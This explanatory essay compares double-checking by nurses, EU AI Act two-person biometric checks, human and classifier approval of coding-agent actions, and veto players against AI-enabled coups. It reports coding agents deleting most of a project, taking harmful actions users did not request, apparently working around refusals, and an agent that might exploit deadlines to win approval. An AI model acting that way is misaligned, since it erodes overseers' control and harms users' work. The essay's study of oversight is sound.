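Hospital rules often leave this distinction vague. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All of them required a double check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 78 percent required one for all medicines given to children. Only 63 percent required the check to be independent, and 26 percent gave any detail about how to do it or why independence mattered. The researchers also surveyed 48 of the trusts' medication safety officers,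 and only 4 percent said practice always followed policy.

### What the second nurse did in Sydney

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, sent trained observers to nine wards of the children's hospital, where they followed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared what each child received with the medical record.

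The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, and its policy explained the procedure step by step. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1 percent), a primed check for 92.5 percent, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

| Hospital's rule | Errors per 100 doses, one nurse | Errors per 100 doses, two nurses | Odds of an error with two nurses compared with one |
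|---|---|---|---|
| Double check required | 71 | 72 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Double check optional | 37 | 29 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

The error rates look high because the reviewer counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose could involve several. The last column adjusts for differences between the patients, nurses and circumstances, and a figure below 1 favours the double check. The ranges in brackets show how uncertain the estimates are.

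Westbrook and colleagues detected no benefit from a second check where the hospital required one. They had only 231 doses without a complete double check for comparison, so the true effect could be anything from a 35 percent cut in the odds of an error to a 21 percent increase. With only 36 independent checks, they could not tell whether checking independently would have helped.

Where a second check was optional, nurses asked for one on about a quarter of the doses, and those doses had fewer errors. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often, perhaps because they were unsure of something, and a colleague who hears a specific doubt has a reason to look carefully. But nurses also asked more often when they were not multitasking, and such differences may explain part of the lower error rate even after statistical adjustment.

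The optional checks also seem to have prevented mainly minor errors. Before any adjustment, potentially moderate or serious errors affected 7.5 percent of the doses two nurses checked and 6.6 percent of those one nurse checked.

### Other studies of double-checking

In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One, from a Finnish hospital, found that the odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses checked. Another found no statistically significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to show a benefit.

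The good-quality study without a significant result was a simulation by Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*. They planted two errors in a scenario involving a very sick patient. Of the nurses assigned to a double check, 33 percent noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9 percent of those assigned to a single check. For a wrong vial, the figures were 100 and 54 percent. The differences are large, but only 43 pairs of nurses took part, and the two groups handled different drugs. The double-check group handled insulin, which nurses may treat more carefully even when no double check is required.

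A second check did much worse in another simulation, in which children needed emergency resuscitation. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and approved it.

Evidence from hospitals that have dropped the requirement also weakens the case for double checks. Leah Konwinski and colleagues followed 4,417 children in an American intensive care unit that stopped requiring them for high-risk medicines. Westbrook (2026) reports in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that errors, deaths and length of stay did not rise. However, the unit relied on staff to report errors, so its count would miss any that nobody noticed.

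*Medical error in neonatal units* (2026), a survey of 89 Italian units for newborns, gives mixed evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. But units with no double check did not differ clearly from those that checked everything. If double-checking explained the result, the units without it should have done worst. Units that keep better records may simply report more errors.

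### A trial of independent checks

Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when nurses do check independently, in *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* In simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, preparing some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks. The researchers had hidden errors among the medicines.

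The table compares the errors they caught with what two independent checkers would catch. If one nurse misses 33.7 percent of errors, two working independently should both miss only 11.4 percent (0.337 × 0.337).

| Nurses | Caught by one nurse | Expected from two independent nurses | Caught by two nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| At least five years' experience | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
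| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |

Overall, a second nurse added about half the expected benefit. Experienced nurses came close to the full expected benefit. Early-career nurses caught slightly fewer errors when double-checking than when checking alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

Part of the shortfall seems to come from reduced effort, which psychologists call social loafing. Early-career nurses caught 26 percent more errors when they knew they were the only checker than when they were the first of two. Some of the planted errors may also have been hard for anyone to spot, so both nurses would miss them even if they tried equally hard.

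This is the best evidence so far that independent checks can work, but it comes from a simulation. Nurses knew they were in a study, and a real ward has more interruptions than the simulation did. Participants overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

### What the second check takes from other care

In the Sydney hospital, a double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time it took to find one. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that, at about 1,800 doses a day, the checks took 133 nurse-hours a day, or nearly 17 eight-hour shifts, and cost A$2.7 million a year. In 2026 Westbrook gave an estimate of about 300 hours a day for a children's hospital with more than 3,000 daily doses.

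An older Australian trial allows a rough estimate of how much extra nursing time it takes to prevent one error by double-checking. The trial covered about 129,000 doses on wards for elderly patients. Koyama and colleagues report 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, so preventing one recorded error took about 1,160 double checks. The trial's organisers estimated that single-checking would save 17 nurse-hours per 1,000 doses, which works out to about 20 hours per prevented error. If 1 to 4 percent of errors harm a patient, as other studies suggest, preventing one case of harm would take 500 to 2,000 nurse-hours.

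The true figure could be much lower, because the trial relied on charts and incident reports, which miss many errors. A check that prevents one fatal overdose may also be worth many hours. But nurses could spend those hours watching for patients who are getting worse, and a patient in pain has to wait while one nurse looks for another.

Most of this evidence comes from one research group. Johanna Westbrook is an author of the Sydney study, the review and the trial, and campaigns to end mandatory double-checking. An English programme may provide a separate test. Its planned trial would replace some double checks with a carefully designed single check and measure whether costs fall without more harm to patients (Halligan, 2025).

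### How an extra safeguard can make people less safe

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials added guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure, because one event can defeat several safeguards at once, people may do less when others share the job, and an organisation that feels protected may take more risks.

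The designer Don Norman illustrates the first two in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). A DC-10 airliner had three hydraulic lines in case one failed, but an accident destroyed a part of the aircraft that all three ran through. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it still crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though a single crash cannot show that fewer reviewers would have found the mistake.

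If the same thing misleads both approvers, as when every juror believes a lying witness, the second may catch no errors that the first missed. But requiring two approvals lets more errors through than requiring one only if the second approver changes what someone else does.

Reduced effort could have this effect. A nurse in the 2026 trial who checked alone caught about 66 percent of errors. Suppose two nurses err independently, but each catches a smaller share because the other is also checking. If each catches 50 percent, together they catch 75 percent, so the second check still helps. If each catches less than about 42 percent, the pair does worse than one nurse working alone. Effort has to fall a long way for that to happen when the checks are independent, but even a small fall can be enough if the second nurse mostly repeats the first one's mistakes.

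Hospitals may also take the kind of risk Sagan had in mind. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) complains that managers often respond to a serious error by adding a double check when they should redesign the process that caused it. For example, two similar vials stay side by side on the shelf because someone is expected to notice the difference.

Norman adds that conscientious workers will get around a safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs. In Sydney, nurses' odds of completing a required double check were 28 percent lower on wards with electronic records, where both nurses had to log on to a computer. The extra time this took may explain the difference.

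Sagan's argument describes what can happen, not how often it does. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation of a site that kept adding guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses, including the one about shared causes. But a simulation's results depend on the behaviour its designer puts into it. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied that Sagan had shown only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Sagan had already acknowledged this limit to his argument.

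### When a second check helps

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) defends double checks but wants hospitals to use fewer of them. It cites studies in which an independent check caught 95 percent of errors. If one dose in ten is wrong, such a check would leave one in 200 wrong. Most of those studies took place in pharmacies, where staff may be interrupted less and be more used to checking each other's work, so the figure is too optimistic for a hospital ward.

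An independent check works best against one person's slip, such as a miscalculated dose, because a colleague is unlikely to make the same one. It works less well against a confusing label or an unclear prescription, which can mislead both people. Barcode scanning is a better way to confirm that a nurse has the right drug, because fatigue does not affect a scanner. A second person is more useful for checking the settings on an infusion pump.

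The checker also needs to know exactly what to look for. In one simulation cited by ISMP, nurses with a checklist caught 15 percent of wrong-patient errors. When the checklist also prompted them to verify the patient's identity, they caught 80 percent.

Another check helps little when several people have already done the same one. In an example from ISMP, a doctor, a computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have already calculated or checked a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the dose. Nobody has confirmed that the drug is due on that day of the treatment. Checking the date would help more than checking the calculation again.

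Westbrook would let nurses decide when to ask for a colleague's opinion. This would save time and is consistent with the Sydney result for optional checks. But nurses who are confident and wrong will not ask, so a hospital might still require a second check for the few drugs where a mistake could kill.

A second signature can also be useful without catching any errors. Hospitals require two people to handle opioids partly to prevent theft, and a witness can deter a thief without recalculating the dose. Halligan and colleagues add that sharing responsibility reassures nurses. These benefits are reasons to keep some double checks, but they don't show that the checks reliably stop wrong doses.

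### Two people for a biometric match

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also requires a second human check. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on an identification made by certain AI systems until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it, so each of them can block the action. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a software company.

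The rule covers remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17* reproduces this definition. The rule would cover a system that compares a face from a security camera with a database of pictures from the internet. It would not cover unlocking a phone with one's face, because the phone only checks that the user is its owner. European Commission guidance also excludes a camera used to spot banned fans at a stadium entrance, if people have to step in front of it to get in.

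The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception because police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems. How widely the rule applies will therefore depend heavily on whether governments use the exception.

Article 14(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A regulation amending the Act, described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU wanted technical standards and other support to be ready first. Until the requirement applies, nobody can measure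 how well it works.

### What the hospital evidence suggests about the European rule

The word "separately" means that the two checks should be independent, which the nurses' checks in Sydney rarely were. Their hospital had a detailed policy, and nurses usually complied with the requirement for a second nurse, yet only 1 percent of the required checks were independent. According to the AI Act's preamble, automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Such a record would prove that two people had responded, but not that both had compared the faces.

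If the second verifier sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the second check stops none of the wrong matches the first one accepted. The log would still contain two confirmations for each.

Two verifiers who never communicate may still make the same mistakes. A face recognition system picks the most similar faces, so its wrong matches will often be people who look alike. Both verifiers also see the same blurred image, and both know that the system has proposed a match. Other evidence, such as proof that the person was in another city, could reveal an error that a third look at the picture would not.

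Two checks are easier to keep separate in a biometric system than on a hospital ward. On a ward, two nurses usually stand beside the same patient, and one has already prepared the medicine. Biometric software can send a match to two people in different rooms, hide each person's answer from the other and block the next step until both have replied. Article 14(5) requires the system's oversight measures to ensure separate verification, so its makers have a reason to build in these features.

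Verifiers may also find mistakes more often than nurses do, which could help them stay alert. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, two of whom are on a watchlist, and the system wrongly matches one person in 10,000. It would produce about 10 wrong matches and at most 2 correct ones, so the verifiers would get used to rejecting matches. If nearly all the matches were correct, they might stop looking carefully. The same could happen with repeated permission prompts from AI agents.

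If a nurse cannot find a colleague to sign, the patient goes without medicine, but a person whom the verifiers decline to identify can usually carry on as before. A slow second check therefore does less harm with faces than with medicines, unless the system is looking for a missing child or someone about to commit a crime.

Before relying on its verifiers, an organisation could mix known false matches with real ones and compare how many of the false ones get past one person and how many get past two. The 2026 nursing trial planted errors in the same way and found a shortfall that counting signatures would have missed.

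## People approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software. It can read and edit files, run commands and send code to other machines, usually with the same access to the computer as the person who started it. People can control it by allowing or denying each action in advance, in response to a permission prompt, or by reviewing its changes to the software after it finishes.

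People approve nearly all of a coding agent's individual actions, including most of the dangerous ones planted to test them. Finished changes, however, often wait hours for a reviewer, and many never become part of the product. Most of the evidence concerns a single approver, so we know much less about what a second or third would add.

### What a permission prompt shows

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which it reads files freely but asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite") and the exact command. The user can allow the command once, allow it and all similar commands from now on, allow it and leave later decisions to an automatic check, or refuse.

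If a user of Anthropic's coding agent chooses not to be asked again about a command, the permission carries over to later sessions on the same project. Permission for file edits ends with the session. A user who gives standing permission gives up a veto over actions they have not yet seen. The permission can also be much wider than it looks. A user who lets the agent run any Python program has in effect allowed almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

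Other products ask for approval at different points. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor could change files inside the project without asking, while Claude Code, Gemini and Copilot asked first. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval of individual actions in April 2026.

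Many users of Claude Code are now rarely asked to approve an action. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks risky actions in place of the user and blocks those it judges dangerous. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent needs permission to delete certain critical folders even in a mode that skips nearly all checks. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo it, so that people judge only the actions no rule has settled.

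### How many dangerous commands people catch

Users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August the figure was 97 percent.

These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect approver would accept 97 percent of commands if 97 percent were harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, but they may reject a plan just to get a better one, so the difference doesn't show that they should have refused more commands.

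A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who notices. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. They also gave the same commands to the classifier.

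| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason, although the testers who got through that many prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

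By the same counts, requiring the consent of both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both would have stopped 800 more commands than the tester alone, so the value of an extra approver depends heavily on who is already checking.

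Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The classifier also does worse on some other tests. In March it missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions while trying too hard to finish a task. Anthropic's engineers wrote then that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. The later study suggests that such people are rare, at least among paid testers.

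Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where mistakes are more likely to be serious. This could explain part of the gap.

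### Why people approve

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Their answers suggest that they took more care than Anthropic's testers did. People may overstate how carefully they read, and someone can read a command closely without recognising that it is dangerous.

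The interviewees gave several reasons for approving quickly. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped after seeing many similar requests. Another felt that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third said that when something was due in three hours, they read nothing and only tested whether the result worked.

In the survey, 77 percent of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. This caution works when a request looks risky, but it gives little protection against a harmful command that looks like the many routine ones before it.

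Approving without reading can be a sensible use of time. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day, needs 30 seconds to read each one properly, and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The developer would read for more than eight hours for every dangerous command that appeared. If the damage typically takes ten minutes to repair, fixing it takes less time than reading every prompt. If the command could destroy a customer database, the reading is worth eight hours, but much of the loss from skipping it would fall on people other than the developer.

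As users gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer of its actions individually but interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports these findings from an Anthropic study from early 2026. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and after about 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. The share of work steps that users interrupted also rose, from about 5 percent to about 9 percent.

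Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. Intervening can work when a task is gradually going wrong, but not when a command deletes a folder before anyone can react.

Users also give up their vetoes permanently. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had granted at least one standing permission for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" expands what an agent may do, and that nothing in these products narrows it again. Anthropic's auto mode partly reverses this by ignoring the broadest permissions while it is on.

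### Prompts that a careful reader could not judge

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness not yet shown to cause harm.

The researchers counted user review as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information. Six reports involved both. One Cursor user turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

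More careful reading would not have solved the second problem. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks Codex to replace a single word in a file. Codex then asks the user to approve a dense script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement and searches for the result. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run a project's setup program looks routine, but the program may do anything its author has written into it.

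We can't tell from these reports how often prompts work, because people don't write a report when clicking "no" saves a folder. A prompt also might not have prevented the harm in the 80 cases of automatic approval, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting people approve the effects of commands instead of their wording. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before and needed the user less.

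Postponing the veto doesn't weaken it, as long as the change can wait. This works for an overwritten file but not for a password that the agent has already read and sent to someone, so YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files.

### What a refusal stops

A user who refuses a command rejects only that command, so the agent can still pursue the same goal in another way. If the user adds a comment to the refusal, Claude Code passes the comment to the agent, which keeps working and proposes something else. The agent therefore sets the agenda, much as Oregon's school districts did when they called another election.

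One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while fixing a fault. The requests eventually stopped, but the work continued. The interviewee felt that the agent had found a way around the refusals, and they could not tell whether it was still staying within the limits they had set.

An alternative may be what the user wants, such as a way to finish the task without reading a password file. But repeated attempts also make a harmful action more likely to be approved. Suppose an approver has an 80 percent chance of refusing each dangerous version of an action, and the agent tries three versions. The chance that the approver refuses all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, so nearly half the time at least one is approved. Repeated requests would have helped the jobs program in Oakland, which most people wanted, but with coding agents they can weaken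 a check that people need.

Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose whether to refuse one action or rule out a whole approach. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives an instruction not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, the user is brought back in before the agent can try many more versions of the action.

### Outside approval before coding agents

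Companies required people to approve software changes long before AI wrote any of them. A programmer usually submits a "pull request", a set of changes that others can review before someone merges it into the shared code. Many companies also required approval from a senior manager or a change advisory board, whose members were outside the team that wrote the code.

DORA, a research programme now run by Google, examined approval rules in its 2019 survey of software teams. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by people outside the team slowed software delivery. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with a lower rate of failed changes.

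Delaying approval may increase the risk of failure. Suppose a team makes ten changes a week and a board meets every four weeks. Forty changes then go live together, and if the product breaks, the team has forty possible causes to investigate. DORA's data support this link between slow approval, larger releases and more failures. DORA also points out that people far from the work may not understand what a change will do.

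An earlier book from the same research, *Accelerate*, compared four approaches to approving changes. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, teams that used peer review or no approval process performed better than those that needed outside approval for every change. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant relationship with performance.

Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* cites a survey finding that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. This is partly true by definition, because DORA's measure of performance includes speed and approval takes time. The result for failed changes is more informative, since the main purpose of an approval board is to prevent failures. Neither result shows that outside approval causes poor performance, since a company may have added a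 board because its software kept failing.

DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team approve each change, with automatic tests to catch faults early. Many regulated companies must have someone other than the author approve each change. Coding agents make this rule harder to apply. If a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, the developer did not write the code, but nobody independent of the request has looked at it.

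### The queue for agent-written code

LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams, analysed 8.1 million pull requests in its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026). The report distinguishes between pull requests created by agents, those developers wrote with AI help, and those developers wrote without it. The table shows the 75th percentile, the value that a quarter of pull requests exceeded.

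| | Created by an agent | Written with AI help | Written without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes before a review began | 1,055 | 496 | 201 |
| Minutes to review and merge | 382 | 194 | 252 |
| Lines of code changed | 293 | 408 | 157 |

By this measure, an agent's work waited more than 17 hours for a reviewer, compared with less than three and a half hours for a developer's unaided work. Agents' pull requests were larger, and LinearB suspects that reviewers hesitate when nobody clearly owns the code. A developer can also ask a colleague to review the work sooner.

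Companies merged a much smaller share of agents' pull requests than of manual ones. The top tenth of organisations for manual pull requests merged more than 95 percent of them within 30 days, while the top tenth for agents' pull requests merged more than 71 percent. LinearB thinks that many of the unmerged requests were abandoned rather than refused by reviewers. An agent can produce several attempts with little effort, so a team may ask for three and keep one. Agents have also improved since LinearB collected its data, so companies may now accept more of their work.

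Some finished changes get a light review or none. Developers' AI-assisted pull requests were much larger than their unaided ones, yet reviewers finished them faster once they started. LinearB suggests that reviewers may be scanning for obvious problems. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests co-written with AI were merged sooner and had fewer recorded comments and reviews than those written by people alone.

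Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of public code, found no human reviewer for 54.5 percent of the agents' merged pull requests in established projects. An earlier edition put the share at 44.3 percent in June 2026. The two samples had only 268 and 230 pull requests, and Amplifying is still changing its methods, so the rise may not be real. The person who merged a change may also have read it without leaving a formal review.

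The amount of code to review has grown quickly. According to DX's *AI in engineering* (2026), AI wrote more than half of merged code by the second quarter of 2026. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarised that year's research as finding that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability. Reviewers failing to keep up could explain the loss of stability, but so could larger changes or weaker tests. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as amplifying the strengths of good organisations and the problems of struggling ones.

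### How much approval slows the work

Requiring consent should slow work, and the evidence mostly supports this. A prompt takes seconds to answer, but the agent can do nothing until someone answers it. If a task involves 30 prompts, a developer who watches the screen and answers each in ten seconds adds five minutes, while one who checks every ten minutes and answers the one waiting request adds up to five hours. One reason Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gives for replacing the prompts is that users could not start a large task and walk away.

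Among business customers that adopted auto mode, developers who used it produced about 25 percent more pull requests. Keener developers may have switched first, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. More pull requests also mean more work for reviewers, so a team that removes the wait at approval prompts may lengthen the queue for code review.

### The reverse of gridlock

A large number of requests can also turn approval into a formality. Vetoes caused gridlock in the United States Congress and the Polish parliament because people used them, and this blocked some changes that should have passed. A developer at a permission prompt also has a veto, but after the fiftieth request may be approving nearly everything, including actions that should be refused.

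A tired approver lets through commands that they would refuse if they read them, whereas an absorbed veto player has no reason to refuse. The number of approval points is the same on the first prompt as on the fiftieth, but Anthropic's testers were about three times as likely to catch a dangerous command early in a session as later on.

The evidence for this is strong for permission prompts and mixed for finished changes. One likely reason is that the approver's inaction delays different people in the two cases. An unanswered prompt stops work that the approver wants done, so the easiest response is to say yes, whereas an unreviewed pull request leaves the product as it was and mainly delays the person who wants the change, so a busy reviewer can put it off.

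If that is right, the same overloaded person would rush the agent's prompts and delay pull requests. A company could trade one problem for the other by changing who is affected by the delay. If a colleague with no stake in the task had to answer the prompts, the agent would probably spend more time idle. If managers judged reviewers by how quickly they cleared the queue, reviewers would probably approve more pull requests as quickly as people approve the prompts.

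## Three approvers for one AI agent: a worked example

Anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and those people can refuse. If AI systems did their work and obeyed every order, that check would disappear. Some writers on AI therefore want several people to approve what powerful AI systems do, so that nobody can direct them alone.

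For an AI agent that buys a hospital's supplies, the earlier theories and cases suggest that three approvers help most when each knows something the others don't, and that three people could not carefully review every order. They also suggest that requiring all three to agree is much safer for starting an action than for stopping one. Most of these predictions are untested. Researchers have tried panels of AI reviewers, whose members often make the same mistakes, but there seems to be no published experiment comparing one human approver of an agent's actions with several.

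### The people an order used to pass through

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, applies the argument to governments and armies. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, so power is never entirely in one person's hands. Military coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. Forethought fears that a head of state could replace these people with AI systems built to obey one person. The army would not need to be fully automated, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene.

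A large enough group of soldiers can block a coup, but a single soldier is not a veto player, because the commander can find another. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 100 soldiers, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. All 100 will obey only 0.6 percent of the time. If the commander instead uses 100 robots that run the same AI model and always decide alike, with the same 5 percent chance of refusing, all of them will obey 95 percent of the time. Real soldiers influence one another and have often carried out terrible orders, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

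*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its AI model to behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. Such a refusal could stop a coup. But copies of one model are likely to reach the same judgement, so thousands of copies may offer little more protection than one. Whoever controls the model's training might also be able to remove the refusal.

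Forethought also wants people to keep a veto. One option is to have large groups of autonomous weapons act only on orders that several senior officials have approved, with more approvals for bigger changes of strategy and perhaps a court that could veto unlawful orders. Another is to give each junior officer control of a small group of weapons, so that a general would still have to persuade many officers. A single official could block any order under the first option, but an officer under the second could withhold only their own share of the weapons.

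Joint approval helps little if the head of state chooses all the approvers. Officials picked for loyalty would agree to whatever the leader wanted (a case of absorption), while a court with independent judges might refuse. Forethought also warns that overly cautious rules can reduce productivity, which makes them harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto over the military use of AI research. Committees would include people from communities that such technology harms. The committees could block the transfer or deployment of research, but only in circumstances defined in advance. They could not block the research itself or its publication.

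Sahoo and colleagues use a small mathematical model of a chain of six actors who share responsibility. Without a veto, the enforceable share of responsibility in the model is 0.95^5 / 6, or about 13 percent. With a veto, they assume the share is 100 percent, so the model illustrates their proposal but provides no evidence for it. They acknowledge that hostile actors could capture the veto.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) was an early attempt to apply Tsebelis's theory to AI. Belfield treats the development of autonomous weapons in the United States as a change that needed the consent of AI employees, their managers and the government. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military AI project, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Belfield suggests that managers and officials had thought they were the only two veto players.

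The employees' consent mattered because Google could not easily replace them. But it mattered only at Google, and the military continued the project with other companies. If AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, those employees could lose their veto in the same way as soldiers.

### A hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The agent compares suppliers and drafts orders, but it can place an order only when a finance officer, a senior nurse and a security officer all agree. (The hospital and its figures are invented.)

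The agent proposes changing how much of an opioid painkiller the hospital stocks, which is now enough for 4 weeks. The finance officer wants 6 weeks, because larger orders are cheaper, and the nurse wants 12, because a shortage would leave patients in pain. If each prefers the figure closer to their ideal, the finance officer accepts anything from 4 to 8 weeks and the nurse accepts anything from 4 to 20. The result depends on what the security officer wants.

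| Security officer's ideal | Figures the security officer accepts | Figures all three accept |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 4 to 12 | 4 to 8 |
| 5 weeks | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 3 weeks | 2 to 4 | no change possible |

A security officer who wants 8 weeks is absorbed and has no effect. One who wants 3 weeks, perhaps because a large stock attracts thieves, blocks every change. If the hospital instead added ten approvers whose ideals all lay between 6 and 12 weeks, the whole group could still agree on anything from 4 to 8 weeks. The distance between the approvers' ideals therefore matters more than the number of approvers.

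The agent has power because it drafts the proposals. If the hospital has told it to avoid shortages above all, it will propose 8 weeks, the most the finance officer will accept. If it has been told to spend as little as possible, it may propose 5 weeks or make no proposal. The person who writes those instructions may have more influence over the stock than any of the three approvers.

An order's timing also affects what the approvers will accept. If the supply contract is about to end and a refusal would leave the hospital with no painkillers, the finance officer will accept up to 12 weeks, and even a security officer who wants 3 will accept up to 6. Oregon's school districts gained from the same kind of threat. An agent trained to get orders approved might learn that late orders meet fewer objections, and so exploit the threat without planning to.

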